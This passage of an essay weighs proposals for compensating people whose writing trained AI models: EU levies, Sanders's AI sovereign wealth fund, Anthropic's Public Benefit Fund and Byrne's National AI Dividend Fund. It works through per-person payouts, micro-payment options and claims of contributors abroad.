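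Other proposals give different reasons for a levy. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British proposal, calls it "a maintenance budget for governability," which would keep AI lawful and open to audit and sustain the creative industries it relies on. Keller (2025), in *Beyond AI and copyright*, the white paper behind Open Future's proposal, was also more concerned with sustaining public knowledge than with individual creators' rights. A working paper published by India's government in December 2025 would link payments to revenue. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the money would go only to registered rightsholders, which leaves out people who maintain shared knowledge without claiming rights in it. A levy on AI services that replace journalists could also fund human reporting. It would help even a new reporter who has contributed nothing to any model,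 so it would address the complaint about competition rather than pay for contributions.

Open Future does not specify the rate or the size of each share. Suppose that companies sell €20 billion of model access a year in the EU, that the levy is 5%, and that a quarter of the money goes to institutions. That leaves €750 million for creators, which would be about €1.67 each if divided equally among the EU's 450 million people, or 75 cents each among a billion contributors around the world.

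Dividing the money by length would be much less equal. If the fund divided the €750 million equally among the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's training data, the programmer's post would earn about nine-tenths of a cent a year. A book of 100,000 words would earn about €3, and a person who had posted a million words would earn about €30. A collecting society would probably pay more for a book than for the same number of words in forum arguments, but someone would then have to justify the difference.

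### A share for everyone

Public funds avoid these calculations by paying people whether or not they contributed. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies hand over half of their stock to an American public fund. As Zuckerman (2026) summarizes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on the collective cultural work of creators in the United States and elsewhere, so American citizens should share in the wealth.

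That reason is close to the inheritance argument, and it leaves the same doubt about why only Americans should share the wealth. It also refers to creators, but the money would go to citizens, including those who have never created anything. Sanders can defend this if culture is common property, but not if the fund is meant to repay individual contributors.

President Trump has also talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public." Zuckerman warns that a fund might mainly protect the companies. A government that owned half of a developer would lose money whenever a safety rule lowered the share price, and so would citizens who were counting on the dividend. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit. People paid in shares instead of cash would bear that risk, whereas a debt is normally a fixed amount, whether or not the debtor's business succeeds.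 Economists have also warned that the US government would have to borrow to invest in a fund, because it runs a deficit. That objection barely applies to Sanders's bill, which would take the shares instead of buying them.

Anthropic has offered a much smaller stake voluntarily. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the company would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. For every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline, the board could add another 2%. If the value rose by half and the board agreed, the fund's stake would grow to 7% and be worth about twice as much as before.

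The announcement mentions possible donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations," and its example of a problem the fund might address is AI's effect on workers. That reason is based on need, so it would support paying the translator but give the programmer no claim unless AI also threatens her job. The fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that its recipients and governance are undecided. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that the pledge came as the company prepared to sell shares to a public increasingly hostile to AI. The money would be no less useful if it also brought Anthropic good publicity. But a payment is a donation rather than the settling of a debt if the company decides who receives it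 and can't be wrong about whom it owes.

The British member of parliament Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) says the public should get part of the profit when "public capital, infrastructure, data and other scarce assets" help companies create private value. He is thinking largely of data centers, which need land, planning permission and scarce connections to the electricity grid. He also hopes a dividend would make people more willing to accept AI, since only 7% of people in one British poll thought its benefits would be shared fairly.

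Byrne gives a better reason than Sanders for keeping the money in one country. If British taxpayers paid for the grid connection, they can expect a return on it, just as a private investor would. His list also includes data, but as a public asset, like the records of a state health service, whereas the programmer's post never belonged to the government.

A majority of Americans seem to like Sanders's idea. In a July 2026 survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% favored making AI companies hand half of their stock to a "public sovereign wealth fund" (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Critics object that the plan would violate property rights and discourage investment, and that forecasts of job losses are in dispute. They also point out that the wording of such questions affects the answers, since "public" and "wealth fund" sound more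 attractive than, for example, "confiscate." The result also doesn't show what people think the money is for, because someone who fears for her job and someone who thinks companies stole her drawings could both have said yes.

The sum per person depends heavily on who counts as the public. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Five percent of that is $87.5 billion, or about $11 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value for the same day, probably because it counts fewer shares. Five percent of that value would be about $8 per person. Either payment would use up the fund, so it could be made only once. If the fund instead kept the shares' value intact and paid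 out 4% a year, each person would get about 43 cents a year at the higher valuation.

At the higher valuation, half of the company would be worth $875 billion, or about $2,600 for each of roughly 340 million Americans and $107 for each person in the world. The true figures would be lower, since investors would pay less for a company that had to give away half its stock.

### Paying someone nine-tenths of a cent

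The programmer's share of the imaginary levy was 0.9 cents a year, which no bank would send to her. If the fund held her money until it reached €10, she would wait about 1,100 years.

A debtor can't keep money just because returning it is inconvenient. If a shop overcharges a million customers by a cent each, it has $10,000 that isn't its own, however much it would cost to mail the coins back. But no customer could reasonably demand that the shop spend a dollar to deliver her cent. The shop still has to give up the $10,000, and it can look for a way to do so that its customers would have reason to accept.

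The simplest way to pay small claims is to set a minimum payment and hold any amount below it. The person with a million words would get her €30 every year, while the programmer's fraction of a cent would stay in an account. But if the fund returned unpaid fractions to the pot, the smallest contributors would be subsidizing the largest.

The fund could instead hold a lottery. It could pick one in every 10,000 people with posts like the programmer's and pay each winner about €90. Everyone would have the same expected payment as before, and the fund would have to identify and pay only the winners. Most people would get nothing, though, and a creditor doesn't normally have to accept a lottery ticket in place of money.

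Spending the money on something contributors use has the opposite weakness, because everyone benefits a little without being paid. Cy-près awards have the same problem. Spending on a shared benefit is probably still the best choice for sums this small. The programmer would get more from a forum that stayed open than from a fraction of a cent, and she posted there because she wanted people to be able to find such answers. People could keep the right to claim their share in cash, and those with larger shares would have a reason to do so.

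This works only if the money goes to something that contributors in particular have reason to want. If a developer spent the same amount on cutting its prices for everyone, the programmer might approve, but it would be an odd way to pay her, because people who contributed nothing would get the same discount. The developer also can't keep the money just because contributors are hard to reach. If it owes a billion people a cent each, it should pay out $10 million whether or not anyone claims it.

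### Contributors abroad

Suppose the programmer lives in Nairobi, and an American company that trained on her post sells most of its subscriptions in the United States and Europe. If each country taxed its own AI market and paid only its own residents, her share would depend on how much Kenyans spend on chatbots, even though her post helps customers in Ohio as much as customers in Kenya.

Copyright law only partly solves the problem of paying people in other countries. Foreign authors could claim from the Anthropic settlement only if somebody had registered their books in the United States, which many foreign publishers have no reason to do. Open Future proposes charging foreign companies on their European sales. Collecting societies often have agreements to pass money to societies in other countries, but these agreements help only people who belong to a society.

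If payment is for contributions, where a contributor lives shouldn't matter, so a levy in Europe should pay the programmer in Nairobi as much as someone in Berlin for the same post. If the money is rent on humanity's common inheritance, her neighbor who never wrote anything should get a share too. Eleven dollars is nearly three hours' pay at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage that Kandpal and Raffel used, so equal shares would mean most to people in poor countries. A fund based on need should pay them first. Only a reason like Byrne's, that the money is a return on what a particular public invested, justifies excluding people abroad.

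Governments will find it much easier to tax AI companies to benefit their own voters than to benefit people abroad. That may be a reason to start with national funds, and citizens may have other good reasons to want them. But if a government justifies the tax by saying that people all over the world wrote the training data, and then spends all the money at home, it still owes foreigners the share that the developers owed them.
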